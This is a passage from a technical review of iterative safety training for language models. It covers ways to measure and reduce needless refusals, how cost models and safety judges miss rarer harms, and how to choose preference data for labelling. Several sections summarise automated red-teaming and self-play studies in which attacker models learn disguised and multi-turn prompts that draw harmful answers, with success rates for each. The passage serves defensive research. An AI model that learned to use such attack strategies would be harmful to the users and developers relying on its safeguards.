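correct refusal rate = refused harmful prompts / all harmful prompts

The harmless prompts in this calculation are borderline ones, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" Both rates usually rise when a policy becomes more cautious. To find out whether it has also become worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, a team can borrow a measure from signal detection theory:

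discrimination = z(correct refusal rate) − z(overrefusal rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The rates below are invented.

| | Correct refusals | Overrefusals | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier round | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Later round, more cautious | 97% | 15% | 2.9 |
| Later round, worse judgement | 90% | 15% | 2.3 |

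Overrefusal triples in both later rounds, but the likely causes differ. If discrimination stays the same, the team should look at the cost limit, the multiplier and the amount of safety data. If it falls, the scoring models may be scoring borderline answers wrongly, or the training data may lack such answers. The discrimination measure assumes that the policy's estimates of how harmful prompts are roughly follow a normal distribution, so small changes in it don't mean much.

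Counting refusals also requires defining what counts as one. *XSTest* (2023), a widely used test of exaggerated caution, distinguishes full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. If a user asks how to smash a piñata, suggesting that they decorate it instead is a full refusal because it doesn't answer the question. Refusing and then answering, as one of Meta's versions did with the roast jokes, is a partial refusal. The researchers labelled the answers by hand because refusals take many forms and vary between models.

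Their definition of compliance includes any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate or irrelevant, so a policy whose answers are too hedged to be useful would still count as compliant. Repeated safety training could produce such answers, so a team should also have people rate how useful the compliant answers are, and report vague answers separately from refusals.

Researchers still use *XSTest* alongside newer sets. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) combines it with clearly harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and with OR-Bench Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, to test models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The paper reports 1,974 prompts in OR-Bench Hard-1K, almost twice the 1,000 in its name. A team that reuses the set should check that every prompt in its copy is harmless, because correct refusals of harmful prompts would inflate the overrefusal rate.

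*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, a successor to *XSTest*. On its 340 safe prompts, DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these rates only roughly indicate what a good policy can achieve. The four models tested rarely refused definitions or safe instructions, but they often refused role play, private details about fictional characters and safe contexts. A low average refusal rate across all prompt types can therefore hide the fact that a policy refuses most role play.

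The rates of 3.9% and 5.4% also correspond to only about 13 and 18 refusals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving successive policies the same prompts makes smaller changes detectable, because the team can ignore the prompts on which nothing changed. Suppose 20 prompts go from answered to refused between two rounds, and 6 go from refused to answered. If the two policies were equally likely to refuse, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

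Public benchmarks become less informative once developers train on similar prompts, so a team also needs a private set of harmless requests from its own users, covering each category of harm in its rules. It should test the starting policy and every later one on this set, with the same sampling settings. Models that refused few safe XSB prompts also tended to refuse fewer unsafe ones, so a low overrefusal rate is good only if the model still refuses the requests it should.

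### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for Anthropic's original problem is to have labellers choose the best answer instead of the worst. Bai and colleagues planned to do this, but in early attempts crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful reply, and they made mistakes. Giving the two jobs to different people should help. Labellers should also be able to mark two answers as equally harmless, so that a refusal isn't ranked above another harmless answer just because they had to pick one.

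Better labels still leave the scoring model to work out the rule behind them. Mu and colleagues write the rules down and use them directly in the reward. A content policy sorts each request into one of three groups: those that call for a brief refusal, those that call for a more sympathetic refusal, and those the model should answer. A language model then checks simple statements about the reply, such as whether it apologises, judges the user or complies. The total reward is

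reward model's score + sum of (weight × feature)

where each feature is the probability that a statement, or a combination of statements, is true. For a request that the model should answer, a complete and helpful reply ranks highest and a refusal is unacceptable. Their 6,700 training conversations deliberately include borderline requests, for example to classify a harmful text without writing a new one.

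Mu and colleagues measured the result with an F1 score, an average of safety and usefulness that is low if either one is low.

| Training method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | 97.1 |
| Helpfulness data only | 95.8 |
| Human feedback on safety | 91.7 |

The model trained on human safety feedback scored lower than a model trained with no safety preference data. If it was perfectly safe, its score corresponds to a usefulness of only about 85%. The rule-based model was about as safe and refused far fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence that labelling can cause overrefusal, since changing the source of the feedback reduced overrefusal while the goal stayed the same.

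Rules are particularly useful in repeated rounds because they rank a needless refusal as unacceptable even if the latest labels contain hardly any useful answers to compare it with. But they only work if the system correctly identifies the request as harmless. If the moderation model misclassifies the frozen-computer question as a request for violence, the rules will reward a refusal every time. The grader also needs to be capable. The smallest model tested judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

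OpenAI's later approach, called safe completions, depends less on sorting requests. It trains the model to be as helpful as possible within limits on what the answer may contain, so the model can give general information on a sensitive topic while leaving out dangerous details. This should suit borderline prompts whose purpose is unclear. But it also depends more on how the answers are scored, and a cost model that reacts to the word "kill" would still make mistakes.

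Harmless counterexamples are the simplest addition to preference data. For every kind of harmful prompt, the team collects harmless prompts with similar wording and has labellers prefer useful answers to refusals. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes harmless prompts into the safety training of reasoning models and reports much lower overrefusal than other methods, on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Its reward has separate terms for safe reasoning, harmless content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. On harmful prompts, the usefulness term rewards constructive advice along with the refusal, which is close to what Bai and colleagues had in mind. The method also changes how training selects prompts and resolves conflicts between safety and reasoning, so its results don't show how much the harmless prompts contributed.

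A team can also correct refusals after training. The system built by Chang and colleagues compares the model's first reply with an estimate of whether the request deserves a refusal, and intervenes only if the two clearly conflict. It can replace a harmful answer with a standard refusal, but to correct a needless refusal it has to ask the same model to try again. Retrying works less well if safety training has left the model unable to give a useful answer. Because the correction system can also hide that the model is getting worse, each round's tests should be run with it switched off.

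### An experiment that isolates the effect of rounds

None of this evidence compares early and late answers while holding everything else constant. A small experiment could do that with four training sets:

| Who wrote the labelled answers | Without borderline prompts | With borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | A | B |
| Third-round policy | C | D |

All four sets contain the same number of pairs and the same share of harmful prompts. Sets A and C use identical prompts, as do B and D, and the borderline prompts replace other harmless ones. One group of labellers judges all the answers in shuffled order under one set of rules. The team trains new reward and cost models on each set, then a policy against each pair of models, always from the same starting checkpoint. The cost limit, the KL penalty and the number of steps stay the same. Running several random seeds per set would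 show how much the results vary by chance.

If C produces more overrefusal than A, the later answers are at least part of the cause. If D and B don't show the same difference, borderline prompts protect against it. If A and C give the same result but both are worse than B and D, the cause is the missing prompts rather than the rounds. The team should compare the policies at similar rates of correct refusal, or use the discrimination measure, so that a policy doesn't look better just because it refuses less of everything.

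Two more tests would help explain a difference in overrefusal between A and C. Training again with a fixed multiplier would show whether the later data causes refusals by raising the weight on cost or by causing particular answers to be scored wrongly. Resampling set C to match set A's shares of both-safe, mixed and both-unsafe pairs would test whether the shortage of harmful answers is responsible. If overrefusal stays high after resampling, the cause must be something else about the later answers, such as their wording.

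This design tests the effect of one late batch of data, but damage may also build up over several rounds. To test that, the team can run two series of three rounds, with the same prompts, labelling rules and number of new labels in each round. The current policy writes the answers in one series, and the starting policy writes them in the other. Both series accumulate safety data at the same rate, so a growing gap in overrefusal between them would be the effect of labelling answers from newer policies.

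Labelling 10,000 pairs for each of the four sets would cost about $30,000, which is manageable. This estimate uses the price Dai and colleagues paid, about $70,000 for roughly 95,000 pairs, or 74 cents a pair. A team could first run the whole experiment with a fixed safety classifier as the labeller, as long as the team checks that the classifier doesn't favour apologies.

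## Finding harms that later rounds no longer show

A team can find overrefusal by asking the model harmless questions and counting the refusals. Blind spots are harder to find, because a harm that is missing from the labelled data is often missing from the test prompts too.

### How a blind spot forms

Suppose in one round the policy often answers questions about murder weapons with a refusal that also names suitable weapons, and labellers mark these answers as unsafe. After training, the policy gives plain refusals to every such prompt in use, so in the next round labellers only compare one plain refusal with another. If the team retrains its cost model on these new labels alone, no example shows that a refusal with a dangerous detail is worse than one without. The cost model may still score such answers correctly because of its earlier training, but the loss no longer penalises it for mistakes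 on them.

The error matters once a policy trains on it. An answer that names weapons may score higher on helpfulness than a plain refusal, and only the cost model discourages it. If the policy starts giving such answers again on prompts the team samples, labellers will see them in the next round and the new labels will correct the cost model. The error persists if the answers return only on prompts the team doesn't sample.

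*FLoRA* (2025), a robotics paper, demonstrates the forgetting step. The researchers took a reward model for closing a drawer and fine-tuned it on a small set of preferences for a new style of movement. The model then gave high rewards only in a narrow range of situations, and a robot trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. They call this "catastrophic reward forgetting". Robotics preference sets often contain only hundreds or a few thousand comparisons, so a safety round with 30,000 pairs may cause less forgetting overall, but even a large round may have only a few hundred labels for a single category of harm.

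A harm category can cause trouble even when some examples of it remain in the training data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorts training and test prompts into harm categories and pools the results of three models trained with standard DPO. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, 29.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 16.5% in the others. Economic harm made up 3.4% of the training data and had a harmful-answer rate of 32.6%, while physical harm made up 12.2% and had a rate of 8.3%. The shortage of examples may not explain the whole difference, since some categories may be harder than others. The rare categories together made up 38.6% of the test prompts but 14% of the training data, so an average weighted by the training data would have hidden much of the problem.

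### Gone, rare or untested

When a harm disappears from the labels, the labels don't show whether the policy has stopped producing it, produces it too rarely for the sample to catch, or produces it only on prompts that nobody tries.

The difference between a harm that is gone and one that is rare is a matter of sample size. If a fraction p of answers is harmful, the chance that n independent random answers include none is

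(1 − p)^n

If a harm occurs once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no examples of it. Finding no harmful answers in a sample of that size rules out only rates above about 6 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The sample size needed to rule out a given rate is about three divided by that rate, so to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 answers with no harmful ones among them. A rate just under that limit would still produce almost 1,000 harmful answers per million requests.

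These numbers apply to each kind of harm separately. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of 14 categories takes about 42,000 answers, 3,000 of them to prompts in each category.

The answers also have to come from different prompts. Suppose one prompt in 500 draws a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, so the overall rate is again 1 in 1,000. If a team collects 3,000 answers by sampling 30 for each of 100 prompts, there is an 82% chance that none of those prompts can draw a harmful answer. With one answer to each of 3,000 prompts, the chance of missing the harm is 5%.

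Extrapolation can extend a test beyond the number of answers a team can label. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a given harmful behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can forecast the worst case for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. This method uses information that a count of harmful answers discards, since a query with a 1% chance of a harmful answer is a warning even if the sampled answer was safe.

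Neither a larger random sample nor a forecast helps with kinds of prompts that the sample doesn't contain. For example, three thousand safe answers to single questions are little evidence of how a model behaves when a user works toward a harmful goal over ten turns.

### Harm that the labeller doesn't recognise

The arithmetic above assumes that the labeller recognises a harmful answer. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never judged an answer harmful with that much confidence when people had labelled it safe. Two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 15 and 16 of those 30. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the overlap would be about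 three.

The researchers then trained policies with Jev's probability as the safety reward and used other judges to track the harm Jev missed. According to their main reference judge, the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs, but in most of them it became a larger share of the remaining harm. For example, if harmful answers fall from 10% of all answers to 1%, and the ones Jev misses fall from 1% to 0.5%, the amount of missed harm halves, but its share of all harm rises from a tenth to half. When the researchers converted Jev's probability to a yes or no, the amount of missed harm increased in both runs.

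A second automated judge may not help much. In an audit of answers from late in training, people found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. The best of several language-model judges, including frontier models, caught one of the ten. This is a small sample, but the result and the overlap between classifiers are together a good reason to have people label a random sample of confidently passed answers in every round.

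### Less varied answers

A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time narrows the data even if the prompts stay varied. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses (a measure of how unpredictable they are) fell continuously during training. Models don't always lose variety at the same stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares a "Think" and an "Instruct" model that went through the same three stages. The Think model lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate example answers, and the Instruct model lost most of its variety during DPO. Reinforcement learning then made the Think model's answers more varied in meaning on most tasks. A team should therefore measure variety after every stage instead of assuming that each round reduces it.

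Raising the sampling temperature makes rare answers more common. A temperature of T raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the first word decides whether an answer refuses or complies, and the policy complies once in 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
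| 0.7 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 100 |

A team that labels answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 would almost never see this harm, but users of a product that runs at 1 would. The effect is less tidy in real answers than in this example, because many words contribute to the outcome and high temperatures eventually produce nonsense. Rates measured at a high temperature also don't apply to normal use.

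Sampling from several checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) adds answers that the current version no longer gives. Bai and colleagues did this. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta also varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2.

If an old checkpoint answers a prompt harmfully 30% of the time and the current one does so 0.1% of the time, about 30% of pairs with one answer from each will contain one harmful and one safe answer, compared with only 0.2% of pairs with two answers from the current checkpoint. However, the old checkpoint's answers show only old kinds of harm. A cost model might also learn to recognise that checkpoint's style instead of the harm, so the team should include some of its safe answers too.

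### Red teaming over several rounds

Another way to keep harmful answers in the data is to update the attacks whenever the policy changes. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *MART* over four rounds, using two copies of a 65-billion-parameter model. One copy wrote prompts meant to draw unsafe answers, and they trained it on the prompts that succeeded. They trained the other on its own answers that reward models had scored as both safe and helpful. The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe.

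| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Newly written attacks | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

In the second round, results on the fixed prompts suggested steady progress, but new attacks succeeded slightly more often than before. The researchers stopped after the fourth round because only about 10% of attacks succeeded, too few to provide enough new training data. In the last round, they had already tried to collect more by sampling several answers per prompt at different temperatures. They suggested that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, including some written by people.

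The improvement was smaller in people's ratings than in the reward model's scores. On the fixed prompts, people marked 17.2% of the original model's answers and 8.0% of the final model's as unsafe, so the reward model overestimated the harm at the start and underestimated it at the end. It also underestimated the harm in GPT-4 and other models that had not been trained against it, so the change doesn't prove that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model may miss the subtler harm that remains in safer models. Ge and colleagues scored helpfulness, which fell by 3–4% on one test set between the first and fourth rounds, but they didn't directly measure refusals of harmless prompts.

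In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds with an attacking model and a target model, both built on Llama-3-8B. In each round, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the target answered each one five times. A classifier labelled the answers, and the researchers trained both models with DPO. On a fixed test set, the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. They also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target.

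| Attacker | Starting target | Target after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| After round 1 | 88% | 59% | 15% | 7% |
| After round 2 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 25% |
| After round 3 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 74% |

The final target resisted the first attacker almost completely, but the newest attacker, whose prompts it had not yet trained on, succeeded 74% of the time. A team that retested only with its original attacks would have concluded that the harm was nearly gone. Success rates for the older attackers kept falling, so the target didn't forget its earlier defences. In the two tests *SEAS* includes on harmless prompts, wrongful refusals stayed about level on XSTest and fell on 300 prompts written to look like attacks.

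When Diao and colleagues also trained the starting target just once on the data from all three rounds, it gave harmful answers to 26.75% of the test prompts, compared with 7.0% after three separate updates.

*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) finds that most of the improvement comes in the first two rounds and that the curve flattens near the fourth. Freezing the attacker increased attack success by 12.8%. Overrefusal was lower than with two other defences. A flat curve could mean either that the target has become robust or that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. Testing with an attacker from outside the loop can distinguish between the two.

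### Attackers that learn alongside the policy

In self-play, attacks and defences improve together during a single training run. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both attacker and defender, a method called Self-RedTeam. When they instead trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker ended up using a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. A team that trains an attacker once against last round's policy may therefore collect thousands of prompts that all test the same weakness.

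Half of the starting prompts in this method are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse one of them, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. It can still refuse many harmless prompts, however. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 53% of disguised harmless prompts when it trained without reasoning privately before each move, compared with 94% when it trained with that reasoning.

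*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that using one model for both roles can make attacks less varied and less difficult, for example because the attacker starts refusing to write harmful prompts. *MAGIC* (2026) also uses separate models, and adds a reward for refusing only harmful requests. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, build on that design by rewarding the attacker for trying combinations of harm and attack style that it has neglected. They compared the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B:

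| Method | Harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts | Disguised harmless prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| *MAGIC* | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| *DACE* | 6.8% | 99.4% | 94.0% |

All three methods made the model much safer, and it still answered most harmless prompts. But the classifier that judged this test also supplied the training reward for *MAGIC* and *DACE*, so any harm it doesn't recognise is missing from the table. Yu and colleagues rescored the models with two other judges, and *DACE* kept its lead over *MAGIC*. The overlap that Lee and colleagues found between judges makes this result less reassuring.

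*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) adds a memory of past failures to self-play, so that the model keeps practising on attacks it once failed to resist. Six attack methods succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B an average of 2.0% of the time with this replay and 5.1% without it. The trained models refused 24–25% of the prompts on OR-Bench, fewer than with four other defences. The paper reports no figure for the models before training, so it isn't clear whether self-play raised or lowered the refusal rate.

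### Whether attack data helps with ordinary requests

The longest relevant experiment with human attackers ran for 20 rounds and tested reading comprehension, not safety. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to write statements about ten paragraphs, and a model classified whether each statement followed from its paragraph. One group wrote statements without seeing a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

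For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements were the best training data. By the twentieth round, a model trained on the third group's statements made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than one trained on ordinary statements. The test wasn't designed to fool models, so the advantage wasn't limited to adversarial examples. Wallace and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Kaushik and colleagues, in which a single round of adversarial data helped only on adversarial tests. Two or three rounds may therefore be too few to judge the value of adversarial data.

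On datasets beyond the ten paragraphs, all three final models did only about as well as their starting model. The third group's sentences also became more grammatically complex over the rounds, while the other groups' stayed about the same. Repeated attacks can therefore cover familiar material thoroughly while becoming less like the way people normally write.

The *SEAS* results show a similar imbalance in safety training. Over the three rounds, the rate of harmful answers fell from 63.4% to 5.7% for disguised requests, but only from 52.7% to 17.0% for plainly worded ones. By the end, a plain request was about three times as likely as a disguised one to get a harmful answer. This difference is not visible in the overall rate of 7.0% because, judging from the three final rates, only about one test prompt in nine was plainly worded. A team that adds more red-team prompts in every round therefore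 still needs to test a sample of ordinary harmful requests and report those results separately.

### What targeted prompts can and can't restore

Targeted prompts, like the red-team prompts in Dai and colleagues' later rounds, are the best way to keep mixed pairs (one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt) from disappearing. If an attacker succeeds 74% of the time, up to 38% of random answer pairs will be mixed, compared with at most about 5% for a policy as safe as Beaver-v3. *SEAS* trained its target model on such pairs.

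But targeted prompts restore only the harms that the attackers think of. *DACE* makes its coverage explicit by sorting attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 attack styles. Late in training, its attacker used 88% of the 120 combinations, compared with 46% for *MAGIC*. However, the entropy figures that Yu and colleagues report correspond to about 32 equally common combinations for *DACE* and 29 for *MAGIC*, so *DACE*'s attacker seldom tried most of the extra combinations.

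The grid covers single prompts, but Yu and colleagues also tested attacks spread over several turns. These eventually succeeded on 94.9% of harmful goals against the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 79.1% after training, so the defence transferred only slightly to this new kind of attack. Covering every attack on a team's own list doesn't show how well the model resists other attacks.

### Replaying failures and testing unfamiliar harms

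To detect harms that return, a team can save every prompt that has ever drawn a harmful answer and retry them all on each new policy. It needs to sample several answers per prompt, because an attack that works 20% of the time would be missed 80% of the time with one answer, but only about 11% of the time with ten.

Yu and colleagues define a measure of forgetting for this purpose:

forgetting = average of (success rate now − success rate then)

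The average covers the attacks that succeeded in a given earlier round. This measure can miss forgetting in two ways. If an attack is included because its only attempt succeeded, its recorded rate is 100% even if its true rate is 20%, so success appears to fall by 80 points without any change in the policy. The team should measure the old rate again with fresh answers from the saved policy. The measure also ignores the rounds in between. An attack that worked 80% of the time in round 1, 5% in round 2 and 40% in round 4 scores −40 points, although the policy has become more vulnerable to it since round 2. Comparing each result with the lowest rate in any earlier round would show this 35-point rise.

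A test list should keep every attack, even those the policy now resists, because later training could make them work again. Some methods drop such attacks from training, which saves time. The training memory in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* drops an attack once the model handles it well enough, so one lucky refusal could remove an attack that still works 30% of the time. *DACE* requires more evidence before it drops one.

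Replay covers only known failures. To estimate how the cost model would handle an unfamiliar harm, the team can leave one whole category out of its training data, test it on that category, and repeat this for each of the others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a similar test of a classifier for harmful prompts. On three of four topics it had never seen, the classifier did about as well as a version trained on everything. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy dropped to 62.2%. A category with a drop like that needs its own labels in every round, because examples of other harms don't replace them. Judging answers may be harder than judging prompts, so a cost model may not generalise as well. The team should still train the released policy with a cost model that has seen every category.

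The last check uses the cost model's fixed test set, which should already include the kinds of unsafe answers that the policy no longer writes. The results of this check and the replay together determine what to do next.

| | New cost model flags the old unsafe answers | New cost model misses them |
|---|---|---|
| Policy resists the old prompts | Continue | Restore the old labels and retrain the cost model |
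| Policy fails on them again | Return the prompts to policy training | Retrain the cost model first, then the policy |

Ordinary monitoring would miss the top-right case, because the policy still looks safe and the damage would appear only after another round of training. To find it, the team should compare the previous and new cost models on the fixed set, one category at a time. If the new model misses clearly more harms in a category than the previous one did, the team should restore that category's labels before training the next policy.

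## Choosing which prompts and pairs to label next

Restoring old labels only recovers judgements people have already made, so a team also has to decide which prompts and answers to label in each new round. In Dai and colleagues' third round, both answers were safe in 83% of pairs, so labelling at random in a late round would use most of the labelling budget on pairs that show little about where harm begins.

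Active learning means spending the labelling budget on the examples expected to teach the model most. The team samples far more answers than it can afford to label, scores every candidate pair by how useful its label should be, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to labellers. After retraining the model, the team scores the remaining pairs again.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The simplest rule is predictive uncertainty: label the pairs whose winner the reward model is least able to predict. If the model gives answer A a probability p of winning, its uncertainty in bits is the entropy

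H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.29 bits when p is 95%.

A reward model may predict 50% for a pair of answers for two reasons. People may be evenly split, as with two equally good refusals, in which case further labels will keep splitting evenly. Or the model may not yet have learned which answer people prefer, in which case one more label could help a lot.

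Training several reward models makes it possible to tell these cases apart. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, use a formula for how much a label should reveal about which model is right:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

| | Two equally good refusals | Disputed pair |
|---|---|---|
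| Predictions of four reward models | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% |
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of the entropies | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Plain uncertainty sampling gives both pairs the maximum score of 1 bit, so a late round could use thousands of labels on refusals that people like equally well. Those pairs have zero information gain. In the disputed pair, both responses might refuse a question about murder weapons, but one also names a weapon, and only two of the four models have learned to penalise that. The information gain for this pair is less than 1 bit because even the correct models give a one-in-twenty chance that a labeller will disagree with their prediction.

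*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar rule called infomax, which picks the pair whose predicted probabilities vary most across the models. Both rules miss errors that all the models share. If all four models wrongly give the harmful answer a 95% chance of winning, the pair scores zero because their predictions don't vary. Models trained on the same labels often share errors, especially when they are small networks on top of one frozen language model, as in both of these papers. None of the networks can use a distinction that is missing from the frozen model's representation.

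Including a model from an early round could help with harms that later models no longer handle well, though some of the selected pairs would only show that the old model is out of date.

### Near-copies in the same batch

These scores value each pair separately, but a team usually labels hundreds or thousands of pairs before it retrains. Suppose the pool contains two copies of the disputed pair. The first label provides 0.71 bits of information. It makes two of the models 19 times as credible as the other two, so labeling the second copy adds only about 0.17 bits. Labeling more copies can't bring the total above 1 bit, because the only open question is which two models are right.

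When Melo and colleagues selected batches by disagreement alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. To correct this, they added a term for variety:

score = information gain + β × variety of the selected prompts

The variety term favours prompts in parts of the embedding space that the labelled data hardly covers, and the method updates the term after adding each pair to the batch. According to the paper, nonsensical prompts could score highly if they are scattered across that space. This could be a problem with automated red-teaming, since some attacks add gibberish to a request.

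### Designs that cover untested differences

An information-based design asks which differences between answers the existing labels have already tested. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, represent each answer as a list of features. Let z be the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair. The pair's score is

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + sum over labelled pairs of p(1 − p) z zᵀ

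Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant, and p is the current prediction for each labelled pair. H grows in the directions in which labelled pairs differ, which lowers the score of new pairs that differ in the same way.

For example, suppose one feature measures length and another measures dangerous detail. The team has labelled 100 pairs that differ only in length, by one unit, with predictions near 50%. If λ is 1, H is 26 for length and 1 for detail. Another pair like these scores 0.20, while a pair that differs only in dangerous detail, by one unit, scores 1. Two nearly identical refusals have a z close to zero, so the rule skips them. However, the rule can prioritize differences in dangerous detail only if the features represent them.

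Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can give very poor results on a rare prompt. In their example, the labels on the common prompts push the reward model toward the wrong answer for one rare prompt. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, the model gets that prompt wrong at least 98% of the time. Something similar could happen if people preferred the more detailed answer on every common prompt and the rare prompt asked for something dangerous. The proof measures a policy by its result on its worst prompt, which suits safety better than an average would, but Das and colleagues constructed the example to be difficult.

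In their experiments, the rule did better than random selection with GPT-2 on film reviews and with Gemma-2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Some designs fix the whole selection in advance. D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximize the determinant of H, which spreads them over many kinds of difference. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's data, a version of this design that ignored incoming labels led early on and then stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but caught up later, since it uses each new batch of labels to choose the next pairs. The paper's own method was more accurate than either.

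### Rules that favour large gaps or good answers

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) select data for DPO by almost the reverse of uncertainty sampling. They choose the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, in the hope of finding confident mistakes. These mistakes produce the strongest DPO updates, so the rule helps when the policy is often confidently wrong, which is most likely early in training. Once the policy is well calibrated, labellers disagree with only one in twenty of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence.

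*CoAct* (2026) includes this rule as a baseline but describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty, which is the opposite of the original rule. A team that copies a rule from a later paper should check whether the original chooses the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pairs.

Other rules concentrate on good answers. In double Thompson sampling, which Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested, the team draws two reward models at random and pairs the answer that one scores highest with the answer that the other scores highest. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) choose the prompts with the largest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best answer's value.

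These rules help identify which answers the policy should produce. But a cost model also has to detect bad answers, including ones the policy no longer produces, and double Thompson sampling would rarely select an answer for labelling if every reward model already scores it low.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

| | Model trained | Source of labels | Compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
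| Mehta and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Gains of over 13% in some tests |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia, each under 1 billion parameters | GPT-4, up to 768 labels | Win rate 1–6 points higher on average |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model built on Gemini Nano | Simulated labeller | About a tenth of 30,000 labels for the same win rate |
| Melo and colleagues | Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter model | People | 33% and 68% fewer labels on two summary datasets |

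Of these four studies, only Mehta and colleagues' included harmful requests. These appeared in one of its four datasets, and the results for them weren't reported separately. Mehta and colleagues describe their results as somewhat noisy, because they could run only a few repetitions.

On film reviews, Muldrew and colleagues found that the large-gap rule's advantage over random selection shrank as the number of labels grew. With 256 labels, the win rate was 82% for the large-gap rule and 76% for random selection. With 768 labels, it was 90% and 88%. There was no clear difference in the first batch of 128, since the model had not yet learned anything about the labeller's preferences.

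Dwaracherla and colleagues got the largest saving with double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. They suggest that it kept gathering information about answers that earlier labels had already shown to be poor. Some of that information could be useful for a cost model, so a rule that does worse on helpfulness might still do better on safety, though none of these studies tested this.

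Melo and colleagues used human labels and measured how well the reward model predicted them. On summaries of Reddit posts, choosing pairs by disagreement alone did no better than random selection, but with the variety term added, the method needed 33% fewer labels. The reduction was about the same when they built the reward models on language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters. They didn't train a policy, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction would carry over to one.

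### Experiments from 2026

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the labeller compared the two on which 100 versions of the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary training with 200,000.

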